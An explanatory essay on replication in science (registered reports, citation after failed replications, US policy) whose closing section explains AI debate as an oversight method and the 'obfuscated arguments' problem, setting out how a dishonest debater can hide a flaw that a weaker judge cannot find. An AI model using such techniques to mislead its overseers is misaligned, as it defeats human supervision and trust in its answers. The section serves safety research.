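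Agreeing on a design in advance also restrains critics, much as it restrains original authors who have approved the plan for a replication. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) argues that opponents of a theory who help to settle the design lose some of their freedom to dismiss the evidence afterwards.

But a journal controls only publication, and other researchers still decide what to cite. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings were cited more, among registered reports as well as ordinary papers. A null result in a registered report therefore gets as much credit as a positive one from the editor, but probably less from researchers who could cite it.

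### Fewer positive results

If the format works as intended, registered reports should contain more null results than other papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. An earlier conference version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, explains that the ordinary papers were drawn at random from psychology articles that used a phrase such as "test the hypothesis", and that partial support counted as support.

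The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find. If every hypothesis had been true and every study had 90% power, 90% of the results would have been positive. Most studies have less power than that, and some hypotheses are surely false. One would expect the 44% if about 46% of the hypotheses were true and the studies had 90% power and a 5% false positive rate.

Some of the gap could come from who uses the format and for what kind of study. Researchers with a risky idea have good reason to choose a journal that will publish a negative result. By one count, about half of the hypotheses in registered reports also come from replications, which often fail. Replications of ordinary psychology papers succeed about half the time, so the other hypotheses would have to come out positive about 40% of the time to give 44% overall. This rough calculation combines different samples,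 but it suggests that replications don't explain much of the gap. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens think a plausible factor is that the format reduces publication bias, false positives or both.

Preregistration alone seems to have less effect than registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistering with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered studies. It also summarises earlier comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, who found lower shares but counted registered reports among the preregistered papers. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (2026) covers 515 studies that linked brain measurements to psychological traits, of which only 26 mentioned a preregistration.

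| Comparison | Positive, plan fixed in advance | Positive, other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues (preregistered, including registered reports) | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz (preregistered, including registered reports) | 64% | 79% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (preregistered) | 81% | 97% |

The gap is widest for papers that a journal had promised to publish. That makes sense, because authors may still not submit a preregistered study with a null result, and editors may still reject it. These groups of papers differ in other ways, though, and the brain studies needed only one significant association to count as positive.

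### Large heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure used to judge whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Suppressed trials can't explain much of this change, because the institute publishes nearly all its large trials. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

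Registration forces investigators to name the primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other cardiovascular measure showed a significant benefit. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two positive trials were among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000.

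Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other causes. Trials used placebos at about the same rate in both periods, and companies contributed to nearly all the later trials, which, if anything, should have favoured positive results. They could not rule out better ordinary heart care, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, or the institute's closer involvement in designing the later trials.

Roughly 17 of the 30 early trials, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones, had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which is often easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. This difference doesn't explain the drop, because among the trials that counted illness or death, about 7 of 13 were positive before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin decline to call registration the cause, because so much else changed around the same year. Still, investigators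 in the 12 trials with a positive result elsewhere in their data could have picked that result as their primary outcome if registration had not prevented it.

### Ratings of quality

A journal that accepts null results might be accepting duller or weaker work. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, tested this by having 353 researchers each review a registered report and an ordinary paper on a similar topic. The sample contained 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the procedure. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a journal or a lead author. Reviewers scored eight criteria before seeing the results, seven after seeing them, and four after finishing the paper.

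The registered reports scored at least as well on all 19 criteria. They did much better on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality, and about equally well on novelty and creativity. Reviewers who doubted the value of the format gave similar ratings. But the blinding was only partial, the Center for Open Science described the study as observational, and several of the researchers worked for the Center, which promotes registered reports.

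None of this shows that findings in registered reports replicate more often. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review of the psychology literature presented in June 2026, found only limited evidence of any kind. The potential benefits it lists include better reporting of null results, more transparency and higher study quality.

### The Protzko retraction

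The best-known study that tried to link such practices to replicability was retracted. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported on four laboratories that had spent six years discovering 16 new effects and replicating them, using preregistration, large samples and openly shared methods. The effect was significant in 86% of the replications, compared with about half in earlier projects. UC Santa Barbara called the result "an existence proof" that researchers could find new effects and replicate them at a very high rate. Protzko and colleagues took it as grounds for confidence in the practices.

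Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer sent the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, a critique. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, records that the investigation lasted more than seven months. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), lists these concerns:

- the authors had misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test;
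- they had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the paper said they had;
- they had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data;
- they had reported the data and analyses incompletely.

The project began largely as a study of whether effects shrink as researchers repeat the studies, and the high replication rate became the main story later. The paper recommended preregistration, but its authors had chosen their headline analysis after seeing the data and described it as planned.

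The design also lacked a comparison group, because all four laboratories used all the recommended practices. Better reporting would not have fixed this. The high rate could have come from preregistration, large samples, or the kind of effects the laboratories chose to pursue.

The retraction notice contains no accusation that anyone invented data, and the laboratories seem to have replicated most of their effects. So some new findings in social science can replicate well, which few people doubted. The retraction removes the evidence that preregistration was the reason these did. It doesn't affect the comparisons of positive results or the heart trials, which used other data.

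The paper was not a registered report, and the journal's reviewers did not catch its false statement about preregistration. At stage 2 of a registered report, reviewers would have had the plan and instructions to compare the paper with it. The case therefore gives more reason to distrust the word "preregistered" than to distrust registered reports.

### Do researchers follow their plans?

Protzko and colleagues were unusual mainly in how much attention they got. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) cites a study in which only 13% of medical trials reported outcomes fully consistent with their registration.

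*A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)* (Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent check, covering studies that record electrical activity in the brain. The team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, 15 of the 92 papers (16%) followed their plans fully, and on average a paper's details matched 60% of what its authors had registered. Some of the other 293 studies must still be under way, but preregistration does nothing to get a finished study published. Clayson's study was itself a registered report, and his team listed where it had departed from its plan.

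Deviating from a plan can be justified, since the plan may turn out to be unworkable or worse than an alternative, but it does harm when readers don't know about it. Defenders of registered reports reply that the format makes deviations easier to catch. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that reviewers assess both the plan and the finished paper, whereas a reader of a preregistered study has to look up the plan and compare. Some papers also list their own deviations. *Oscillatory and Aperiodic Contributions to EEG Event‐Related Time‐Frequency Metrics During Cognitive Control* (2025) includes in its list an analysis that a reviewer had requested.

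This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on reviewers doing the comparison, and outsiders can check the reviewers' work only if the plan is public. In 2018, only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required public plans. In a later count of 213 journals, 87% did. The Transmitter's figures combine registered reports with ordinary preregistrations, so we can't tell from them how much better the stricter format does.

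### Delay, exploration and who chooses the format

Stage 1 review usually adds several months before a study can start. This delay is a serious problem for a researcher on a two-year contract, and worse in medicine, where an ethics committee may insist on approving every change that a reviewer requests. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, regard the common objections, including this one, as unwarranted. Researchers who submit ordinary papers often lose as much time later, as one journal after another rejects them, though nobody seems to have measured which route takes longer overall. PhD students or postdoctoral researchers were first authors of 77% of 141 stage 1 submissions to four journals, but that figure leaves out researchers who never submitted because they couldn't wait. The objection does hold in fields where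 an experiment takes days and its result determines the next one.

Registered reports also suit exploratory work badly, because a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for has little to write in a plan. Authors can add exploratory analyses at stage 2 if they label them, and most do. They can also use data others have already collected, as in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (2025), which drew on a long-running study of British families. But these options only allow exploration alongside a planned test. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues more broadly that psychology could replicate every finding and still have a pile of unconnected results. Stage 1 reviewers can ask whether a question matters, but they see only one study at a time.

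These limits may help explain the modest uptake. By 2022, only 94 of the roughly 300 journals offering the format had published a registered report, 591 in all. Preregistration is growing from a low base. In research on the brain's response to mistakes, the share of studies that registered at least part of their data processing in advance rose from 3% in 2020 to 15% in 2025. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), a study of sports science, had to enlarge its sample because so few articles were preregistered.

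Self-selection is the hardest objection to answer, because careful researchers may choose registered reports and would have done careful work anyway. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but matching papers does not ensure that their authors are alike. Random assignment would make the groups comparable. HigherGov's *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format* lists a grant from the US National Science Foundation for such a trial. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes the work now under way with that grant, which tests a narrower policy. When reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses, randomly chosen authors submit a plan and can have their paper accepted before they do the extra work. By the end of May 2025,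 a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, five of which had reached a final decision. The main outcome is the time to that decision, so even the full trial will provide little evidence about whether the findings replicate.

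## Whether credit is in fact withheld

A journal can refuse to publish a study, but once the study is in print, its credit depends on the scientists who read and cite it. No one tries to replicate most published findings, so they keep whatever credit they first earned. We can therefore see whether scientists follow the norm only when a replication fails. If they do, they should then cite the original less often, or at least mention the failure when they cite it.

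### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers from three replication projects: 41 in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate, judged by the significance criterion, had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

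Most of that gap opened before anyone had tried the replications, so it isn't evidence about withholding credit. After the replications were published, the gap narrowed by about one citation a year, which could be chance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked roughly 2,000 later papers that cited the studies that failed to replicate, and only 12% acknowledged the failure.

Andrew Gelman and Carol Ting (2024) criticise the study in a blog post with the same title as the paper. They note that the press release said unreplicable papers were cited "153 times more", when the difference was 153 citations. They also think it is a mistake to classify papers as replicable or not by whether one replication passed a *p*-value threshold. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the relative size of the replication's effect instead, the link with citations was weaker (*p* = 0.057), and they concede that there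 may be no gap in the psychology project alone. The title's claim is therefore uncertain. These criticisms affect the 12% figure less, since readers should hear about a contrary result even if it was ambiguous.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. A reader of the blog post offered a simpler explanation, that surprising results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention. The citation data can't distinguish between these explanations.

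Later studies compared citations before and after the failure, using different controls.

| Study | Papers replicated | Compared with | Effect of a failure on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel (2022) | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | Down 5% to 9%, not significant |
| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology, all failures | The same papers' earlier trend | Down 14%, and more as years passed |
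| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics, 111 of them failures | Unreplicated papers with similar citation histories | No detectable fall |
| Ankel-Peters and colleagues | 53 in the *American Economic Review* | The same papers' earlier trend | No visible fall |

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports the largest effect. Its model predicted that an average paper would receive about 24 citations a year without a failed replication and about 21 with one. But psychologists were turning against small, surprising experiments in the same years, which could have reduced these papers' citations anyway. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) guarded against such trends by matching each paper with others from the same year and field that had nearly the same citation count each year. It found no citation penalty in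 economics.

Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied comments that the *American Economic Review* prints on its own papers, the most visible kind of challenge. The 56 comments published from 2010 to 2020 drew about 7 citations a year each, against 74 for the originals. Even in three of the profession's most careful journals, only 41 of 205 references to the originals came with a citation of the comment. The pattern held when the researchers counted only comments that they or the authors involved thought later papers should cite.

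On the most favourable psychology figures, if citations fall by 14% and 12% of the remainder mention the failure, about 76% of the original citations continue without mentioning it (0.86 × 0.88). The true share is probably higher, since von Hippel found that under 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication.

A failed replication should not end all citation of a paper, because a low-powered failure is weak evidence and people also cite papers for their methods. The authors and critics whom Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed often disagreed about whether the original contribution had held up. Citing a paper without mentioning the failed replication is harder to excuse, because a citing author who disbelieves the replication can say so in a sentence.

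Some of the silence about failed replications must come from not knowing about them. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* describes FLoRA, a database that links more than 2,100 original studies to their replications. Where the failed replication appears may also matter. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a finding fell sharply when the same journal published the failed replication, and when the original authors admitted that it undid their conclusion. Publishing in the same journal looks less effective in practice, given what happened to the *American Economic Review* comments. Original authors rarely make such an admission; 37 of the 56 comments drew a reply.

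### Retraction

Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper, has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers, which found that yearly citations fell by 65% and 69% relative to matched papers. But a journal needs strong grounds to retract a paper. The publisher Wiley, for example, requires a major error that would invalidate the conclusions, but a single failed replication does not "conclusively refute" a claim, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The paper on signing a form at the top was retracted only after others exposed its invented data, not when its authors failed to replicate it.

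Surveys of retractions can't show how often a failed replication leads to one, because they start from retraction notices, not failed replications. Of the 3,631 notices in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* that gave a reason, 42% cited questionable data or interpretations. That category combines unexplained irreproducibility with suspected fraud and honest artefacts, so the share due to failed replications is unknown. In economics, a failed replication usually seems to lead to a comment rather than a retraction.

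Retraction can be quick when it happens. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a median of 18 months from publication to retraction, though 31% took more than three years. *Retractions in cancer research* reports an average of 2.3 years for papers published between 2005 and 2014 and 7.3 years for those from the previous decade. This difference does not show that correction became faster, because the survey ended around 2015 and could include recent papers only if they were retracted quickly.

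These delays cover all causes, and a failed replication usually takes longer. In Clark and colleagues' sample, the typical paper appeared in 2007 and the failed replication in 2017. More than three quarters of the economics replications in Coupé and Reed's sample came three to eight years after the original, but the sample excluded any that came sooner. Treves, Chinn and Krofel (2026) call papers that survive in this way "vampire" articles, and propose a rule of thumb for how many failed attempts of each type should be enough to call a finding irreproducible. Journals have no agreed number.

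### Forecasting which findings will fail

If people could recognise weak findings by reading them, scientists could withhold credit early and skip most replications. SCORE's human forecasters, who worked in two groups, were right about three times in four. In repliCATS, experts held a structured discussion of each claim before estimating its chances of replicating. In Replication Markets, people traded on the outcome, and the price served as a forecast. Automated systems, including a market of trading bots, were less reliable, and the Center for Open Science notes that these results support machine forecasting less strongly than earlier studies did. SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a simple shortcut is unlikely to replace the forecasters.

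Forecasts of replication do more good when they decide which claims to rerun than when they decide which to credit. Suppose 50 of 100 claims would replicate, and forecasters are right about 76% of those that would and 76% of those that would not. If journals credited only the claims that forecasters favoured, they would credit 38 that would replicate and 12 that would not. The credited claims would be much more reliable than the whole set, but 12 others that would replicate would get no credit. If the 50 doubtful claims were rerun, and those that replicated were credited too, journals would recover those 12. Then 50 of the 62 credited claims (81%) would be sound by this test, with half as many replications as rerunning everything.

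A forecast also should not be used as a verdict because forecasters presumably rely partly on how plausible a claim sounds, and correct claims can sound implausible. The *Lancet* could not at first find a reviewer who believed in stomach bacteria. Nobody's career depended on the forecasts in SCORE. If credit depended on them, authors would learn to write papers that forecasters like, and would probably find it easier to write for an automated score than for a panel of experts.

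### The American order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which sets nine criteria for the science that federal agencies fund and use. ASME's *White House Issues ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’ Executive Order* lists the criteria, which include reproducibility, transparency, falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review and the acceptance of negative results. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), the government's science office had 30 days to issue guidance, and agencies had to report progress within 60 days.

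The White House presented the order as a way to stop officials misusing science for political ends. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed it as a "sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. Behavioural scientists have more direct experience of failed replications than most, but their federation's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (FABBS, 2025) calls some of the order's assumptions debatable, including its account of falling trust in scientists.

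The order's critics object less to the nine criteria than to who applies them. The order revoked scientific integrity policies from the Biden years, and Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) notes that a "senior appointee" in each agency will run enforcement. Critics fear that such an official could set aside sound studies that nobody can repeat, such as a study of people exposed to a chemical spill. The spill study's fate depends largely on whether the official asks for reproducibility or replicability. A checker with access to the records can reproduce the analysis, but nobody can replicate the study, however good it is. If the official requires replication, the burden of proof falls on whoever wanted protection from the chemical.

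The agencies' plans have so far changed little. WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* counted nine plans, which largely reinforced existing policies. The American Institute of Physics's news service (AIP) quotes Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, who applauded the National Science Foundation's plan for mentioning cultural change, and Maryam Zaringhalam, who read the plans as pushing back against the idea that sweeping change was needed. However, the fear about unrepeatable studies concerns regulatory decisions rather than plans. A year after the order, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argued in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the order had already weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently and speak honestly.

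### Paying for replications at NIH

NIH has gone beyond writing plans and paid for replications. Its first scheme, which Congress required, offered $50,000 a study. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* pointed out that this could be too little. It also noted that only the original researchers seemed able to apply, since applicants had to give the protocols and materials to the contractor who would do the work. Such a scheme can help researchers confirm results they are confident in, but those who doubt their own results will seldom apply.

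In April 2026 NIH announced a broader Replication and Reproducibility Initiative, and in May it awarded prizes for identifying research in critical need of replication and for strategies to replicate it. That month its advisers also considered a larger programme, R3PEATS, which according to its slides would include replication centres and research on which practices make findings replicable. The advisers worried that only a small group of studies would be selected, and NIH responded by adding nationwide calls for small projects. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has also proposed a journal for replications and null results, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The journal would address a problem described by the think tank IFP, in which junior researchers who can't recreate a famous result often assume they made a mistake and move on, so the failure goes unreported for years.

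### What strict enforcement would cost

SCORE drew its claims from 3,900 papers. At NIH's figure of $50,000 per replication, replicating one claim from every paper would cost $195 million, and those papers are a small part of ten years of social science. Replicators' careers also suffer. In slides for its advisers, NIH attributed the shortage of replications to academic culture as well as cost. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor of the *American Economic Review*, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that comments do not earn the same "points" in tenure decisions as other papers. The effect on citations is less certain. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024) compared 428 economics replications with what the replicators might have published instead, and their estimates ranged from a 51% loss of citations to a gain.

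Some fields could not comply with a strict rule. A study that followed people for thirty years takes another thirty to replicate, and a disaster can't be rerun. Even the cancer biology project could repeat only about a quarter of the experiments it chose. The rule would exclude work from these fields for being hard to repeat, which has little to do with whether it is right.

If credit were withheld until a result was reproduced, a true finding in psychology would go ten years without credit at the pace of replication in Clark and colleagues' sample. The researcher who made the finding would need a job long before then.

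One way to spend less on replication is to replicate only findings that others use. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates this policy, with findings becoming candidates for replication once their citations pass the 90th percentile. In the psychology data behind the simulation, nearly 40% of articles had five or fewer citations after three years and only 1.3% had more than 50, so most replications under a universal rule would test claims that hardly anyone relies on. But a finding has to receive credit before it can become influential, so a selective rule can't withhold credit at the start. It can only withdraw credit later, which the citation studies suggest scientists are slow to do.

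## Why an AI debater's argument may be impossible to check

Replications, journal checks and registered reports all rely on people who, given enough time and money, could redo the work or judge the plan for it. The supervisors of an advanced AI system may not be able to do either. If the system writes a proof that no mathematician could have written, its supervisors can't redo the work and may not recognise a mistake in it. AI debate is a proposal for supervising such systems despite this.

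### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They sorted tasks by how people can teach them to a machine. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't demonstrate others, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. For harder tasks, a person may study the finished answer and still miss a subtle flaw. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge that criticism, which may itself be flawed. In a debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the person can judge.

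Two debaters answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks a winner. The two can be copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself. If honest answers win more often, training should teach the model to give them, and afterwards it can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

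"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to choosing a destination, because a debater who stops answering the other's points loses. If both play well, the judge can rely on that single line of argument.

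Counting prime numbers shows more exactly how a dispute narrows. Suppose Alice claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. She has to support her total with sub-claims, smaller claims that together imply it, so she says there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. Bob knows that there are only 4 up to 10, so he challenges the first sub-claim. Alice now claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second, and the judge can check the five numbers from 6 to 10 and find that only 7 is prime. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a false count of the primes up to a trillion would narrow to a single number after about 40 rounds.

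Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. This is encouraging, but each game lasted only six moves, and the debaters could test thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so the honest debater was unlikely to know that the liar was wrong but be unable to show it.

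Irving and colleagues worried more about human judges, who might believe whatever they want to or be confused by unfamiliar concepts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

### Debates between people about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with people in every role. The debaters understood a physics problem that the judge did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, one of which asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team wanted judges to pick the right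 answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered attention away from the weak parts of their argument. The team therefore imposed a structure in which each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and could object to the opponent's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

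The team found further tricks and changed the rules to stop them. A dishonest debater might count the air inside an iceberg as part of "the iceberg" in one round but not in another, so the team let debaters question a saved copy of their opponent. A later rule deducted a few points from a debater for choosing which claim to pursue. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake still gains from pursuing it, because that wins the debate, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points looking for a mistake that isn't there.

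This rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is, as Bob did with the primes. The team had also put the burden of proof on the critic, so an argument stood if the other debater could not point to a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues realised that a dishonest debater could exploit this by making a very large, slightly flawed argument.

### Building an argument with a hidden flaw

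Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had no fix for this trick, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, a few bad steps among many lead to a false conclusion. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad.

The dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. She starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true even though her answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to be substantial enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer. The error is in the sub-claim if it is false, and otherwise in the step from it to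 the answer. She defends each part the same way, with new sub-claims that are also about as likely to be true as false.

Barnes and Christiano give an exact version of the trick using a logic problem. A dishonest debater defending a false answer F chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then support each claim with two more, using new statements of the same kind. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. Every round therefore leaves exactly one false claim, and after ten rounds it is one of 1,024.

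The honest debater can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. This is true, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

| | Sound argument, dishonest critic | Obfuscated argument, honest critic |
|---|---|---|
| The defender says | A flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument | The same |
| The critic says | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it | The same |
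| A step that the judge checks is | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Changing the burden of proof does not solve the problem. Obfuscated arguments win if the critic has to locate the flaw, but a critic who only has to say that there must be a flaw somewhere can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

Asking the debaters for probabilities doesn't help the judge much either. Barnes and Christiano describe a partly written honest argument that already had about 30 steps. The debaters' largest disagreement about any one step was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. If all 30 steps were 96% likely and independent, the whole argument would have only a 29% chance of being right (0.96³⁰). For a 90% chance, each step would have to be about 99.6% likely. A judge who is new to physics can't tell 96% from 99.6%, and Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect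 them to.

They also looked for features that might reveal an obfuscated argument. Such an argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest debater may also have relied on intuition and then have to construct a longer argument for the judge. Both obfuscated arguments and many honest ones are long and can be ruined by one error. An expert might feel that an argument approaches the problem in an oddly messy way, but that feeling comes from having solved many similar problems, and the expert can't easily convey it to the judge.

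The theoretical case for such arguments is stronger than the evidence that people can build them in practice. Barnes and Christiano wrote that they could apparently build one for every physics question they had studied, and they published several examples. But when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that the team had not tested this systematically. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that such arguments work. The team had written some, looked them over and found them convincing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work. The team ran into the problem while trying to make debates succeed, but nobody measured how often obfuscated arguments would defeat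 a competent opponent.

### No prime factor below X, and none above

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. Computers can quickly test whether a number this large is prime, and the test can show that a number has factors without finding them. The honest debater therefore says that RSA-2048 has factors, citing the test result and a proof that the test is reliable.

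The dishonest debater says that it has none. She picks some number X and makes two claims:

- there is no prime factor less than X;
- there is no prime factor greater than X.

Suppose both debaters consider only candidates up to the square root of RSA-2048, since any composite number has a prime factor in that range. One of the two claims must then be false. She chooses X so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side.

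This argument would fail at once with a small number. If the number were 221 and she claimed that it had no factor from 2 to 8 and none from 9 to 14, the honest debater would try a few divisions, find 13 and challenge the second claim. With RSA-2048, he knows from the test that one claim is false but can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could make her split the range repeatedly, and about a thousand correct choices would lead him to a factor. But finding a factor of such a number is so hard that a widely used method of encryption depends on the difficulty.

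He can choose at random which of her claims to challenge, but he will almost certainly choose a true one at some point, and after that every claim she defends is true. She can also say that his proof must contain an error that she can't find. In both cases the judge hears a critic say there is a flaw but fail to point to it.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding a factor. If a capable opponent finds no error in a fairly short proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 provides almost no information. A judge could also learn to reject arguments of this form. They offered the example because it is easy to follow, and thought the physics arguments were harder to recognise. They also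 pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Why a rerun does not help

When a scientific result is in doubt, someone can repeat the work. The equivalent in a debate would be to check every step of the argument. Checking all 1,024 claims in the logic example would certainly find the false one, but debate is meant to spare the judge that work. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone able to check so many steps doesn't need a debate. Both sides could instead write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

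A spot check takes little effort but is nearly useless here. A judge who picks 10 of the 1,024 claims at random has about a 1% chance of including the false one. To have a 90% chance of catching it, the judge would have to check about 922. In an ordinary debate, the judge sees only one claim at the end, and an honest debater who has to guess which way to go in each of the ten rounds reaches the false claim in one of every 1,024 debates on average.

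Debate was supposed to avoid this much checking by using the debaters' knowledge to choose what to check. In the prime-counting example, Bob could count the primes in each half and go straight to the error. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows where the error is, so their choices are no better than the judge's random ones. The honest debater can work out the answer another way and get a different result, but that leaves the judge with two conflicting answers. When OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, physicists could search the equipment until they found the loose cable, but finding the error here means searching the whole argument.

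### Small arguments and robust ones

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. This can happen if the argument is small enough for someone to check all or most of it, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion fails only if at least 100 are false. If the conclusion does fail, a judge who checks 30 steps at random has at most about a 4% chance of missing every false step (0.9³⁰). If a single false step is enough to overturn the conclusion, the same check misses that step 97% of the time.

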